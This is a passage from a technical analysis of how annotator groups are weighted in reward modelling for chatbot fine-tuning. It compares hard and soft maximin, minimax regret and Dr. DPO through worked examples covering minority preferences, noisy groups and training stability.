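The hard maximin solution can be described exactly when the model is flexible enough to make any prediction on any pair. For fixed group weights, the model's best prediction on each pair is q, the weighted mixture of the groups' preferences. Its expected loss is the mixture's entropy, −q · log q − (1 − q) · log(1 − q), which peaks at 0.69 when q is 50%. The adversary therefore picks the weights with the highest average entropy, and hard maximin predicts that mixture. Thudi and Maddison (2024) prove this for groups in *MixMax*. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* gives the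 more general principle that, under log loss, the safest prediction against a set of possible distributions is the one with the most entropy.

On a single pair, hard maximin predicts the mixture of the groups' preferences closest to 50%. If the groups take opposite sides, as in the earlier one-pair example, the margin is zero however strong their preferences are. For example, preferences of 99% and 49% give a prediction of 50%. If one group prefers the first response 90% of the time and the other 60%, the prediction is 60%. If both prefer it 90% of the time, the prediction is 90%.

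With many pairs, the adversary has to use the same group weights on all of them. Thudi and Maddison simulated two groups whose preferences were mirror images on every input, so equal weights gave random guessing everywhere. When they shifted one group's preferences to break the mirroring, no weights could give random guessing on every input. The solution was closer to random guessing than either group's own preferences were, but it still carried some information.

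A pair on which the groups disagree can therefore have a nonzero margin. Suppose the data contain two pairs in equal numbers. Group A prefers the first response 90% of the time on both pairs, while group B prefers it 10% of the time on the first pair and 40% on the second. Hard maximin predicts 43% on the first pair and 61% on the second, which gives each group an average loss of 0.677, slightly better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% on both. Relative to that baseline, group A does worse on the first pair and better on the second, and group B does the reverse.

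In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the maximin effect to the log loss for models built on a weighted sum of features. The solution no longer has a closed form, so they compute it with an algorithm. Their adversary can mix the groups' preferences but can't change the inputs, whereas the adversary in group DRO mixes both. When the groups' inputs differed from the target population's, their method had a lower worst-case loss on the target's inputs than group DRO did.

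The distinction matters for data such as PRISM, in which annotators judged different conversations. A group's loss can be high because its members asked about topics where people's choices are hard to predict. Hard maximin would give that group more weight even if its preferences were the same as everyone else's. A developer looking for a shared preference needs to have every group judge the same pairs or correct for the differences between the pairs they judged.

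### Four ways for two groups to differ

Suppose responses differ in two features, detail and formality. A group with coefficients (1, 0) wants detail and doesn't care about formality. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, C is the identity matrix, and the maximin effect is the point nearest to (0, 0) on the line segment between the two groups' coefficients. The table gives each group's gain as explained variance.

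| How the groups differ | Group A | Group B | Hard maximin | Gains, A / B | Equal-weight average | Gains, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 / 0 | (0, 0) | 0 / 0 |
| Unrelated | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 / 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Shared plus private | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 / 1 | (1, 0) | 1 / 1 |
| One extra preference | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 / 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 / 1.75 |

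When the groups have opposite preferences, they share no preference to be found, and both maximin rules give every response the same score. Pooled training would instead favour the larger group if the groups differed in size. With 80% of the data from group A, the pooled model's coefficients are (0.6, 0). Compared with a model that guesses, this model leaves A 0.84 better off and B 1.56 worse off.

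Maximin is best suited to the case where two groups both like detail but have opposite tastes in formality. It keeps the preference for detail at full strength and drops the formality preferences. Each group gains 1, half of the 2 it could gain from its own model. The equal-weight average gives the same result, though, because the formality preferences are equally strong and cancel out.

The two unrelated groups share no preference, yet the maximin effect keeps half of each group's preference. It therefore includes effects present in only some groups, although Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe it as the effect common to all groups, which ignores such effects. With G unrelated groups, each with its own favourite feature, every feature gets a coefficient of 1/G and every group a gain of 1/G. If PRISM's 75 countries were like this, the result would be a weak average of their separate preferences,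 and each country would get 1/75 of the gain that its own model could give it.

A maximin coefficient can be non-zero even when the groups disagree about its sign. Suppose the two groups' coefficients for detail and formality are (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1), so the second group slightly dislikes detail. The nearest point to zero is about (0.45, 0.50), which still rewards detail fairly strongly. The second group accepts this because it gets some of the formality it wants. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) shows that if a feature has the same sign in every group, its maximin coefficient is not zero. The paper also treats a clearly non-zero coefficient as evidence that the groups agree on the feature's direction, but this example shows that the inference can fail.

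Hard maximin and the equal-weight average differ only in the last case. Let group A be the majority and group B a minority that shares the majority's preference for detail but also wants formality. Hard maximin returns (1, 0), which is the majority's preference. This gives the minority a gain of 1, while the equal-weight average would give it 1.75 and reduce the majority's gain by only 0.25. Even pooled training gives the minority a larger gain than hard maximin. If the minority supplies 20% of the data, the pooled coefficients are (1, 0.2) and its gain is 1.36.

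This happens because the adversary puts all its weight on the group with the least to gain, which here is the majority. The majority's preferences account for less of the variation between responses, so a model can explain less about that group's choices. Comparing the groups by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best it could have, would change the answer, since at (1, 0) the majority already does as well as it would under its own model and the minority gets half of what it would under its own.

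Soft maximin moves between the two answers. Only the minority has a coefficient for formality, so the model's coefficient for formality, t, equals the minority's weight in training:

t = 1 / (1 + exp(t / 4τ))

Here τ is in nats, with explained variance converted to log loss by the factor of eight, so the results are approximate.

| Rule | Coefficients | Majority's gain | Minority's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
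| Equal-weight average | (1, 0.50) | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 1 | (1, 0.47) | 0.78 | 1.72 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 0.1 | (1, 0.31) | 0.90 | 1.53 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 0.01 | (1, 0.09) | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| Hard maximin | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At τ = 0.1 the minority keeps about 70% of the extra gain that the equal-weight average gives it. Lowering the temperature helped the minority in the earlier one-pair example, but here it hurts the minority because that group no longer has the higher loss.

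Hard maximin serves the minority slightly better under the exact log loss. If the features are normally distributed, the minority's choices are slightly noisier than the majority's under a model that ignores formality, so the adversary gives the minority some weight. The coefficient for formality is then about 0.13 instead of zero, still far below the one that averaging gives.

### When the private part is the point

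In signal extraction, researchers want to remove whatever the groups don't share, such as the fluctuations particular to each brain recording. With annotators, a preference that only one group holds may be the one the developer set out to protect. For example, members of a small religion might want answers about food to mention their dietary rules, while other users have no view. Pooled training neglects this preference because the group is small, and hard maximin can neglect it because the other groups don't share it.

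The majority's loss in the last case is a loss of predictive accuracy. Explained variance and log loss both measure how well a model predicts a group's choices, and a model that rewards formality predicts the majority's choices less well because the majority is indifferent to formality. Suppose the two features vary independently across the reference model's responses and follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. Fine-tuning with a penalty of strength β then moves the average response from (0, 0) to θ/β. With β = 1, changing θ from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) leaves the majority's average score at 1 and raises the minority's from 1 to 1.5. The extra formality doesn't make the majority worse off, although it does move the chatbot further from the reference model. Hard maximin withholds this benefit from the minority to keep predictions of the majority's choices accurate.

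Conflicting features can force a real trade-off, for instance if formal answers tend to be less detailed. A developer can't tell from the group losses alone which situation applies, because indifference and opposition both produce a worse fit.

An outlying group also has different consequences in regression and reward modelling. Bühlmann and Meinshausen consider it a strength that adding a group, however extreme, can't move the maximin effect further from zero. But it can move the effect towards zero, which amounts to a veto when the coefficients represent preferences. Suppose nine groups have coefficients of (1, 0) and one has (−0.1, 0). The convex hull contains zero, so hard maximin returns zero, and one group's mild dislike cancels the strong preference of the other nine. In regression, researchers lose only an effect they can't rely on in every group, but in reward modelling the nine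 groups lose most of what they wanted from the chatbot.

A constant prediction is also a safer fallback than an indifferent reward. Predicting the average outcome makes no claim about the features, but a chatbot with an indifferent reward still has to answer. When two responses have equal scores, the fine-tuned policy chooses between them in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model gives the majority's favourite response four times as often as the minority's, the fine-tuned policy will too. Direct preference optimisation has the same property, because it scores a response by how much its probability has changed from the reference model.

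Those habits come from earlier training, often on text to which some groups contributed far more than others, so they may well favour the majority. To make the two responses equally likely, the reward model would have to score the minority's favourite higher by β · log 4, or 0.14 when β is 0.1. Neither hard nor soft maximin is designed to make this correction, because the group losses depend only on the reward model's predictions, not on the reference model's behaviour. So even if a developer reports that the reward model is neutral on a disputed question, the chatbot may not be neutral.

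### Common ground as a target for one shared model

A defender of maximin can accept much of this and still argue that common ground is the right target when everyone has to use the same model. If groups want opposite things, any clear preference in the scores favours one side. The maximin effect favours a side only so far as every group still gains overall, at least in how well the model predicts its choices. The equal-weight average can leave a group worse off. With nine groups at (1, 0) and one at (−1, 0), the average is (0.8, 0). Compared with a model that guesses, each of the nine gains 0.96 and the tenth loses 2.24. People who expect to be in the tenth group have good reason to reject the average, and they might accept a shared model that stays neutral and leaves each group's private wishes to personalised settings.

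This reply works well when groups are opposed and the stakes are high, such as on religion or politics, and when groups share a strong preference but disagree about lesser ones. It is much weaker when one group has an extra preference that nobody else opposes. Few people would say that a neutral chatbot must ignore a wish just because others are indifferent to it, and in that case hard maximin protects no one from anything they would mind. Soft maximin with a moderate temperature handles this case better, as the minority's gain of 1.53 at τ = 0.1 shows, but it provides less protection when groups are opposed. With nine groups at (1, 0) and one at (−1, 0), any temperature above zero leaves a slight reward for detail, and the tenth group does slightly worse than it would with a model that guesses.

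Before choosing, a developer can check whether real annotator groups are mostly opposed, mostly unrelated or mostly in agreement. One way is to fit a reward model to each group on the same pairs and compare the models' margins pair by pair. Pairs on which all the models agree will keep their margins under any group weights. On the other pairs, a dissenting group's margin may have the opposite sign or be close to zero, and only the opposite sign indicates a conflict.

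The comparison must account for statistical error. Guo and colleagues show that the usual confidence intervals for maximin estimates can fail when the groups' preferences are nearly identical or when one group has almost all the weight, as the majority does in the last of the four cases. They propose intervals that stay valid in both situations, based on repeated small random changes to the estimates.

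## When the worst-fitted group is noisy, small or badly drawn

Giving a badly fitted group more weight helps if the model could fit that group better than it does. If the group's loss is high because its members answered carelessly, disagreed with one another, or happened to judge pairs of nearly equal responses, the extra weight barely helps them and makes the model worse for everyone else.

### A group that answers at random

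Suppose one group prefers response A to response B with probability 0.9, while a second group picks at random. If the model scores A above B by a margin m, the group losses are

L_decided = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.1m

L_random = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.5m

At any positive margin, the random group has the higher loss, and its loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so hard maximin keeps the margin at zero. It would do the same with 50 decided groups and one random one.

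| Rule | Predicted preference for A | Decided group's loss | Random group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maximin | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 0.1 | 58.3% | 0.573 | 0.707 |
| Equal-weight average | 70% | 0.441 | 0.780 |
| Minimax regret | 71.5% | 0.427 | 0.795 |

Moving from equal weights to hard maximin lowers the random group's loss by 0.09 nats and raises the decided group's by 0.25. The lower loss doesn't benefit the random group, which has no preference for the chatbot to satisfy. The decided group is much worse off, because fine-tuning with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800 under equal weights and by 28 under soft maximin, but leaves them unchanged under hard maximin.

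But a group that chooses A half the time may be divided rather than careless, with half its members always choosing A and the other half always choosing B. The group loss is the same in both cases, so both maximin rules treat them the same way. A developer can distinguish them by showing the same people the same pair again. Careless annotators repeat their choice about half the time, while members of a divided group nearly always do.

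One remedy is to stop a single group from controlling the objective. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) proposes minimising the average of the k highest group losses instead of the highest alone. With nine decided groups and one random group, k = 5 gives a prediction of 82%. But a larger k also weakens protection for a group the model really has neglected.

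### Minimax regret

Another remedy is to subtract the loss that a group would have even under a model trained for it alone. The remainder is the group's regret:

R_g(θ) = L_g(θ) − L_g*, where L_g* = min over θ′ of L_g(θ′)

Minimax regret chooses the θ that minimises the largest R_g. Chidambaram and colleagues applied the same criterion to mixtures of chatbots, but here it applies to training losses.

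On a single pair, a group's minimum loss is the entropy of its own choices, which is 0.325 nats for the decided group and 0.693 for the random one. A group's regret is its loss minus this minimum. As the margin m rises from zero, the decided group's regret falls and the random group's rises, so the larger regret is smallest when the two are equal. The random group's loss is higher by 0.4m and its minimum is higher by 0.368, so the regrets are equal at m = 0.92. At that margin, the model gives the decided group's preferred response a probability of 71.5%, and each group has a regret of 0.10 nats.

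The game between the model and an adversary shows what has changed. For fixed group weights, the model's best prediction is still the mixture p̄ of the groups' preferences, and the weighted regret is

H(p̄) − Σ w_g · H(p_g)

where H is entropy. Hard maximin's adversary maximises the first term alone, so it puts all its weight on the random group. The second term cancels the credit for a group's own randomness, and the random group's weight falls to 46%. This is still a lot for people with no preference. Regret measures how well the model predicts choices, and a model that predicts 90% predicts coin flips badly.

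In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss, a criterion the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951. Regret is a model's loss on a data source minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on it. In their example, one source always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model has to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both sources, and the loss is the squared error. Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which does slightly better on the noisy source (0.26 against 0.29) but much worse on the predictable one (0.25 against 0.04). Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3, because its largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

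They also give a case that favours the worst-case loss. Suppose one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 for two groups, another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, and the best attainable losses are 0 and 0.4. Minimax regret selects the first model because the first group's regret is very slightly lower, even though the second model would reduce the second group's loss from 0.9 to 0.4. The objection about giving up a billion dollars for a penny applies again here, as it does to any rule that considers only the largest value. Smoothing answers the objection here too, since soft maximin applied to regrets would choose the second model. In the random-group example at τ = 0.1, it predicts 71%, almost the same as minimax regret.

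Agarwal and Zhang prove that a model trained this way on n examples has a worst-case regret, across the distributions considered, close to the lowest any model could achieve. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in general, and to 1/n for squared loss under a convexity condition. Minimising the worst-case loss can't achieve the faster rate, even when the result is measured by worst-case loss, because a raw loss includes noise that cancels out when two models' losses are subtracted. The guarantee is of little use when groups want opposite things. If one group prefers a response 90% of the time and another prefers it 10% of the time, even the best single prediction leaves each group with a regret of 0.37.

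### What minimax regret does to minorities

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the minimax-regret solution in linear regression is the centre of the smallest circle (or sphere, in higher dimensions) enclosing all the groups' coefficients, provided the features vary in the same way in every group. The maximin effect is instead the point in the coefficients' convex hull nearest to zero.

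They also identify when a single group determines each method's result. Group DRO returns one group's coefficients if that group's unexplained variance is at least as large as the loss those coefficients give every other group. The maximin effect is zero whenever one group's coefficients are zero. Minimax regret returns a single group's coefficients only if all the groups have the same ones. In reward modelling, a group that answers at random makes both group DRO and the maximin effect fail in these ways, because its choices are the noisiest and its best margin is zero.

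Minimax regret changes two results from the regression examples of detail and formality. For groups with coefficients (1, 0) and (1, 1), it returns (1, 0.5), so the minority keeps half of its extra preference, whereas hard maximin removes all of it. For nine groups at (1, 0) and one at (−0.1, 0), it returns (0.45, 0), so the tenth group no longer forces the result to zero. However, the explained variance for that group falls to −0.29, whereas hard maximin never leaves a group below zero.

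Minimax regret can also protect a minority less than equal weighting does. In the earlier one-pair example, the majority prefers A 90% of the time and the minority 40%. Minimax regret predicts a 67% preference for A, which gives the minority a loss of 0.82, compared with 0.80 under equal weights and 0.69 under hard maximin. The minority's choices are close to coin flips, so minimax regret treats most of its loss as unavoidable. Whether that is fair depends on the reason for the near-even split. If the members are indifferent, little is at stake for them, but if they hold strong and conflicting views, the rule discounts real dissatisfaction.

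*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) uses regret differently. An adversary changes the learned rewards within a limit, and there are no annotator groups. Fine-tuning against worst-case regret reached a peak score of 1.43, as judged by a separate reward model, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 for two standard training methods and 0.79 for fine-tuning against worst-case reward. These results support the view that worst-case values can be too pessimistic, but they don't test fairness between groups.

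### Estimating a small group's best loss

Minimax regret requires the lowest loss each group could have, which has to be estimated. The obvious method is to train a model on that group's comparisons alone. The model's training loss is too low, because the model partly fits chance patterns, and its loss on new comparisons is too high, because it had little data to learn from. For a simple model with d parameters and n comparisons, each error averages roughly d/(2n). With 20 parameters and 100 comparisons, each error is about 0.1 nats, as large as the regrets in the random-group example. A large network could memorise all 100 comparisons, which would bring the estimated lowest loss to almost zero and turn minimax regret back into hard maximin for that group.

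Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, avoid a separate estimation stage by training one model per group alongside the shared model. On each new example, they estimate regret as the difference between the shared model's loss and the group model's loss. This estimate is biased while the group models are still learning, but they prove that for convex losses the bias fades fast enough to keep a nearly optimal rate of convergence. When groups differ in size, a weighted version gives each group an error bound that shrinks with its own number of examples, so a tiny group's bound remains loose but doesn't loosen the bounds for the others. The method also needs an extra model for each group, which means 75 extra models if the groups are 75 countries.

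Recent medical work shows how fragile estimates of a group's best loss can be. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) group patients by the tests they received, since some tests carry less information than others. To estimate each group's best loss, they train models on part of its data and measure the loss on the rest, splitting the data again to choose the type of model. They then subtract a margin for statistical uncertainty, because too high an estimate would understate the group's regret.

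For one hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which made the regret nearly equal to the raw loss. In this test, where each of four hospitals had different features, the method's largest regret was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the other methods. Konti and colleagues consider the unreliable estimates a likely cause. The method was more useful where groups were larger. On a health survey of 17,005 American adults, changing only the objective from raw losses to regrets lowered the largest regret from 0.275 to 0.264. This gain is small, and they did not test its statistical significance.

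Konti and colleagues prove that errors in the estimates matter only if they differ between groups, since adding the same amount to every regret doesn't change which model is best. Their margin is larger for smaller groups, so subtracting it from the best loss raises those groups' regret more and gives them more weight. Sagawa and colleagues did something similar when they added C/√n_g to each group's loss.

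Small groups are also a problem when maximin uses raw losses. Suppose 75 groups have the same true loss, and the developer measures each on 100 comparisons. A typical standard error is about 0.04 nats, so the highest measured loss will be about 0.1 nats above its true value by chance. Hard maximin then concentrates on a group that is no worse off than the others. Jian and Yang prove a bound on the error in their robust method's parameters. The bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

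Collecting more data from poorly represented people may therefore help more than reweighting the data they have already supplied. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) start with labels that a language model guesses from people's profiles, then replace some guesses with real answers, giving priority to people whose preferences the guesses represent badly. Replacing 20% of the guesses this way, with priority also given to a chosen group, recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy gap between training on guesses alone and training on true labels alone. The preferences were synthetic, so the method may work less well with real annotators.

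Even this method can mistake noise for neglect. If the language model guesses a probability p for a choice whose true probability is μ, the expected squared error is

(p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The first term is the language model's error, and the second is randomness in the person's answer. Ding and colleagues use an estimate of the sum as the benefit of asking. The score is 0.25 both for someone who flips a coin and is correctly predicted at 50%, and for someone who has a 90% preference and is wrongly predicted at 50%. Using only the first term would exclude the randomness and direct questions to the second person. Minimax regret subtracts a group's best loss for the same reason.

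### Mislabelled comparisons or minority preferences

Researchers who study mislabelled data often make the opposite assumption from maximin: if the model fits a comparison badly, the label is probably wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, build this into direct preference optimisation. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

−β′ · log[ (1/N) · Σ exp(−loss_i/β′) ]

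where N is the number of comparisons. This is Li and colleagues' tilted loss with a negative tilt, or soft maximin over comparisons with a negative temperature, τ = −β′. Wu and colleagues describe it as training against the worst case, but the formula uses the reweighting of the data under which the model does best.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting weights. If the model assigns the recorded choice a probability ν, the comparison's weight is proportional to ν^(1/β′). At β′ = 1, a comparison whose recorded choice had 80% probability gets four times the weight of one whose recorded choice had 20%. At β′ = 0.5, it gets 16 times the weight.

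The effect on a minority is easy to calculate for one pair. Suppose a share p̄ of all comparisons favours response A. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best margin:

m = [τ / (1 + τ)] · log(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

A positive temperature shrinks the pooled margin, and a temperature below −1 enlarges it. In the one-pair example, where the minority supplies 10% of the data, p̄ is 85%.

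| Rule over individual comparisons | Predicted preference for A | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive temperature, τ = 1 | 70% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Pooled average | 85% | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 97% | 0.38 | 2.11 |

At β′ = 1 or below, the best margin is infinite and the model predicts A with certainty, although in practice training stops long before that. If everyone preferred A and 15% of the labels were recording errors, 97% would be closer to the truth than 85%. But in this example many of the choices for B come from people who prefer it, and Dr. DPO removes most of their influence. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, so the comparisons alone can't determine the right sign for the temperature.

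Some definitions of noise count a consistent preference as an error. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives the example of an annotator who always prefers one language model's output, whatever its quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats the extra disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts as label noise. Both assumptions suit questions with a correct answer, but on questions about religion or politics, many sincere answers would count as mistakes.

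Wu and colleagues show that randomly flipping labels harms direct preference optimisation, and they report that Dr. DPO helps with or without added noise. However, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that on a public health task with no added noise, ordinary direct preference optimisation scored 55.0 and Dr. DPO 40.0. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to response length, so that the errors favoured short responses. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than the ordinary method. These errors look just like the labels of people who prefer short answers, which is the minority preference that Chakraborty and colleagues set out to protect in their film review test.

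More data from the same source won't settle whether dissent is noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues make a related point about language models trained on the majority vote among their own answers. More votes make the majority more stable but can't correct it when it is wrong, and in general only outside information can reveal the error. For annotators, useful outside information includes who gave each label. If the same people keep choosing the unpopular kind of response, they probably prefer it. If the unpopular choices are scattered evenly across annotators, carelessness or mild ambivalence is more likely.

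A developer who has this information can treat labels and groups separately. Jian and Yang let one adversary flip up to a fraction ρ of a group's labels and another shift the weights between groups. Flipping adds at most ρ · m to the loss on a pair that the model gets right by a margin m, so the model becomes less confident without ignoring the people it fits badly. Using Dr. DPO within each group and soft maximin across groups would discount outliers more strongly, but it would also discount people who disagree with the rest of their group, so the result would depend heavily on how the developer draws the groups.

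### Splitting and merging groups

Duplicating a group has no effect on hard maximin, but it does affect soft maximin. Suppose a developer splits the majority in the one-pair example into three age groups with identical preferences. At τ = 0.1, the margin in favour of A rises from 0.18 to 0.33 and the minority's loss rises from 0.715 to 0.740, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Under soft maximin, splitting the majority into three identical groups has the same effect as adding τ log 3, or 0.11 nats, to its loss, because 3 · exp(L/τ) = exp((L + τ log 3)/τ). Equal weighting is much more sensitive to the split, which cuts the minority's weight from a half to a quarter and raises its loss from 0.80 to 1.00. Lowering the temperature makes soft maximin less sensitive to splitting but more sensitive to a noisy group.

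A developer can remove the dependence on splitting by weighting each group by its share of the population, π_g, much as Li and colleagues' group version uses shares of the data:

τ · log[ Σ π_g · exp(L_g/τ) ]

Weighting groups by their share puts small groups at a disadvantage. A 10% minority's loss has to exceed that of a 90% majority by τ log 9 before the minority gets the larger weight, which is 0.22 nats at τ = 0.1 and 2.2 nats at τ = 1. Using the square root of each share would halve this gap, but splitting a group would then again change the weighting.

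Merging can completely hide a badly served minority. Suppose that in each of two age groups, 80% of people prefer response A 90% of the time and the other 20% prefer it 10% of the time. Both age groups then choose A 74% of the time and have the same loss. A model trained with any rule in this reference that weights by age group predicts 74%, and the people who prefer B have a loss of 1.24, the same as under pooled training.

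### How much demographic labels explain

Whether demographic groups hide minorities in this way depends on how much people within them differ. The best evidence comes from datasets in which many people judge the same material. In one part of DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so differences between groups can't come from differences in topic, as they can in PRISM.

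*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) compared agreement within and between demographic groups on chatbot safety ratings and on judgements of offensive social media posts. Some groups held significantly different views, but which traits mattered depended on the task. Demographic labels are therefore somewhat informative, but a developer can't assume that the same way of grouping annotators suits every kind of prompt.

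Demographic groups explain little of the variation in annotators' judgements. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that demographic, social and behavioural traits accounted for less than 10% of the variance in existing datasets of subjective judgements. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models to predict individual annotators' answers in five tasks. Adding demographic information improved the predictions, largely because it helped the models recognise particular annotators. The models learned little about demographic patterns. This fits Raj's result on how PRISM participants used the rating scale.

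If group membership explains 10% of the differences between people, two members of the same group differ, on average, only about 5% less than two people picked at random. The labels can still be useful, because an effect that is small on average can be large on a few topics, such as religious dietary rules. Before giving a group its own weight, it therefore makes sense to test on each topic whether its members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

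### Weighting people without group labels

Some methods don't need a developer to name the groups. EM-DPO infers types of annotator from their choices. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models to handle shifts in the mix of preferences, for cases where most of the training population holds one view but future users may not share it. Without information about who gave each label, though, a method that emphasises badly fitted comparisons will emphasise recording errors as readily as minority preferences.

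Treating each person as a group avoids the need to draw boundaries. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this when choosing among a chatbot's candidate responses, rather than during training. It values each response by a smoothed minimum of its ratings, using the same formula that Park and colleagues apply to individual rewards. Suppose nine people rate one response 8 and a tenth rates it 2, while all ten rate another response 7. The first has the higher average, 7.4. At τ = 10 its value is 7.2 and it is still chosen, but at τ = 1 its value drops to 4.3 and the second response is chosen instead. A minority's influence again depends on its size, because each person counts once.

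Individual ratings are noisier than group averages, particularly for disputed responses. Zou and colleagues show that the main error in estimating a response's average rating is proportional to the spread of opinions divided by the square root of the number of ratings. A response with twice the spread therefore needs four times as many ratings for the same precision. Few developers have several ratings for each response, so in practice the method often estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores change under small perturbations.

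Personal rating habits can also look like disadvantage. At τ = 1, someone who rates everything two points lower than another person with the same tastes gets 7.4 times the weight. Subtracting each person's average rating removes this distortion, but it also removes any sign that the chatbot serves some people worse overall.

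## Whether smoothing makes training stable

Soft maximin also has a practical argument in its favour, which is that it should be easier to train. Lund and colleagues proposed it partly for this reason, because the largest group loss has a kink wherever two groups tie. Whether training becomes steadier depends on the cause of the trouble:

- Hard maximin can switch back and forth between groups that tie for the highest loss.
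- The objective can curve so sharply that an ordinary gradient step overshoots the minimum.
- Noisy loss estimates from small batches can put the weight on the wrong group.
- The model can memorise a small group's comparisons, so that the group's training loss looks low while its members remain badly served.

Smoothing stops the switching, but a low temperature brings sharp curvature and magnifies noise. It does nothing about memorising.

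### Switching between tied groups

In the one-pair example, a majority prefers response A with probability 0.9 and a minority with probability 0.4. The two groups have equal loss when the margin m is zero. When m is positive, the minority has the higher loss, and its gradient, σ(m) − 0.4, pushes the margin down. When m is negative, the majority has the higher loss, and its gradient, σ(m) − 0.9, pushes the margin up. The gradient of the largest loss therefore jumps from −0.4 to 0.1 at the solution, m = 0, and the steps don't shrink to zero as the margin approaches it.

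With a step size of 1, the margin keeps moving between about −0.1 and 0.4. If the developer stops at an arbitrary point and fine-tunes with β = 0.1, the odds of A over B could change by any factor from 0.4 to 55, whereas the exact solution would leave them unchanged. A step size of 0.1 makes the margin's range ten times narrower. Training then uses the minority's gradient in about four steps out of five, which matches the 80% weight the adversary gives the minority at the solution.

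Without smoothing, developers can still limit the swings by shrinking the step size over time or averaging the parameters over many steps. Soft maximin instead spreads the jump in the minority's weight over a range of margins. The weight rises from 10% to 90% as the margin goes from −4.4τ to 4.4τ, a range of ±0.44 at τ = 0.1 and ±0.044 at τ = 0.01. With a step size of 1, the margin settles at 0.18 when τ = 0.1 but keeps oscillating when τ = 0.01, because a single step can cross the whole range.

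### How sharply soft maximin curves

The second derivative shows how large a step training can take. Write v_g for the gradient of group g's loss, H_g for its second derivative, and v̄ for the weighted average of the group gradients, Σ w_g · v_g. This average is the gradient of soft maximin. Both the group gradients and the weights change with θ, and the weights change at the rate

∇w_g = (w_g/τ) · (v_g − v̄)

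Differentiating v̄ therefore gives

second derivative = Σ w_g · H_g + (1/τ) · Σ w_g · (v_g − v̄)(v_g − v̄)ᵀ

The sum over H_g averages the groups' curvatures, as in any weighted training. The other sum is the weighted covariance of the group gradients, which soft maximin divides by the temperature. This covariance is zero when all the groups have the same gradient or when one group has all the weight. It is large when groups have similar losses but opposing gradients, so the objective curves most sharply there.

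Lund and colleagues print this formula without the factor 1/τ (their ζ) on the covariance. The omission matters at low temperatures. Gradient descent settles at a minimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by the second derivative there. In the one-pair example at τ = 0.01, the printed formula gives a step-size limit of about 6.8, but the true limit is 0.45.

The group gradients in this example always differ by 0.5, so the second derivative with respect to the margin is q(1 − q) + 0.25 · w(1 − w)/τ, where q is the predicted preference for A and w is the minority's weight.

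| Rule | Second derivative at the best margin | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.23 | 8.8 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 1 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 0.1 | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 0.01 | 4.46 | 0.45 |
| Hard maximin | Undefined | None |

Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the largest stable step to about a sixth of its size but reduces the minority's loss by only 0.02 nats.

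With squared loss, the curvature can be unbounded. Lund and colleagues give an example with two coefficients, in which one group's loss is (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2 and the other's is θ₁². When both coefficients equal κ, both losses are κ² and each group gets half the weight, but the gradients are (κ, κ) and (2κ, 0). The covariance of the gradients then adds as much as κ²/(2τ) to the curvature, depending on the direction. At κ = 10 and τ = 0.1, the largest addition is 500, while the equal-weight average of the losses has a curvature of 1 in the same direction.

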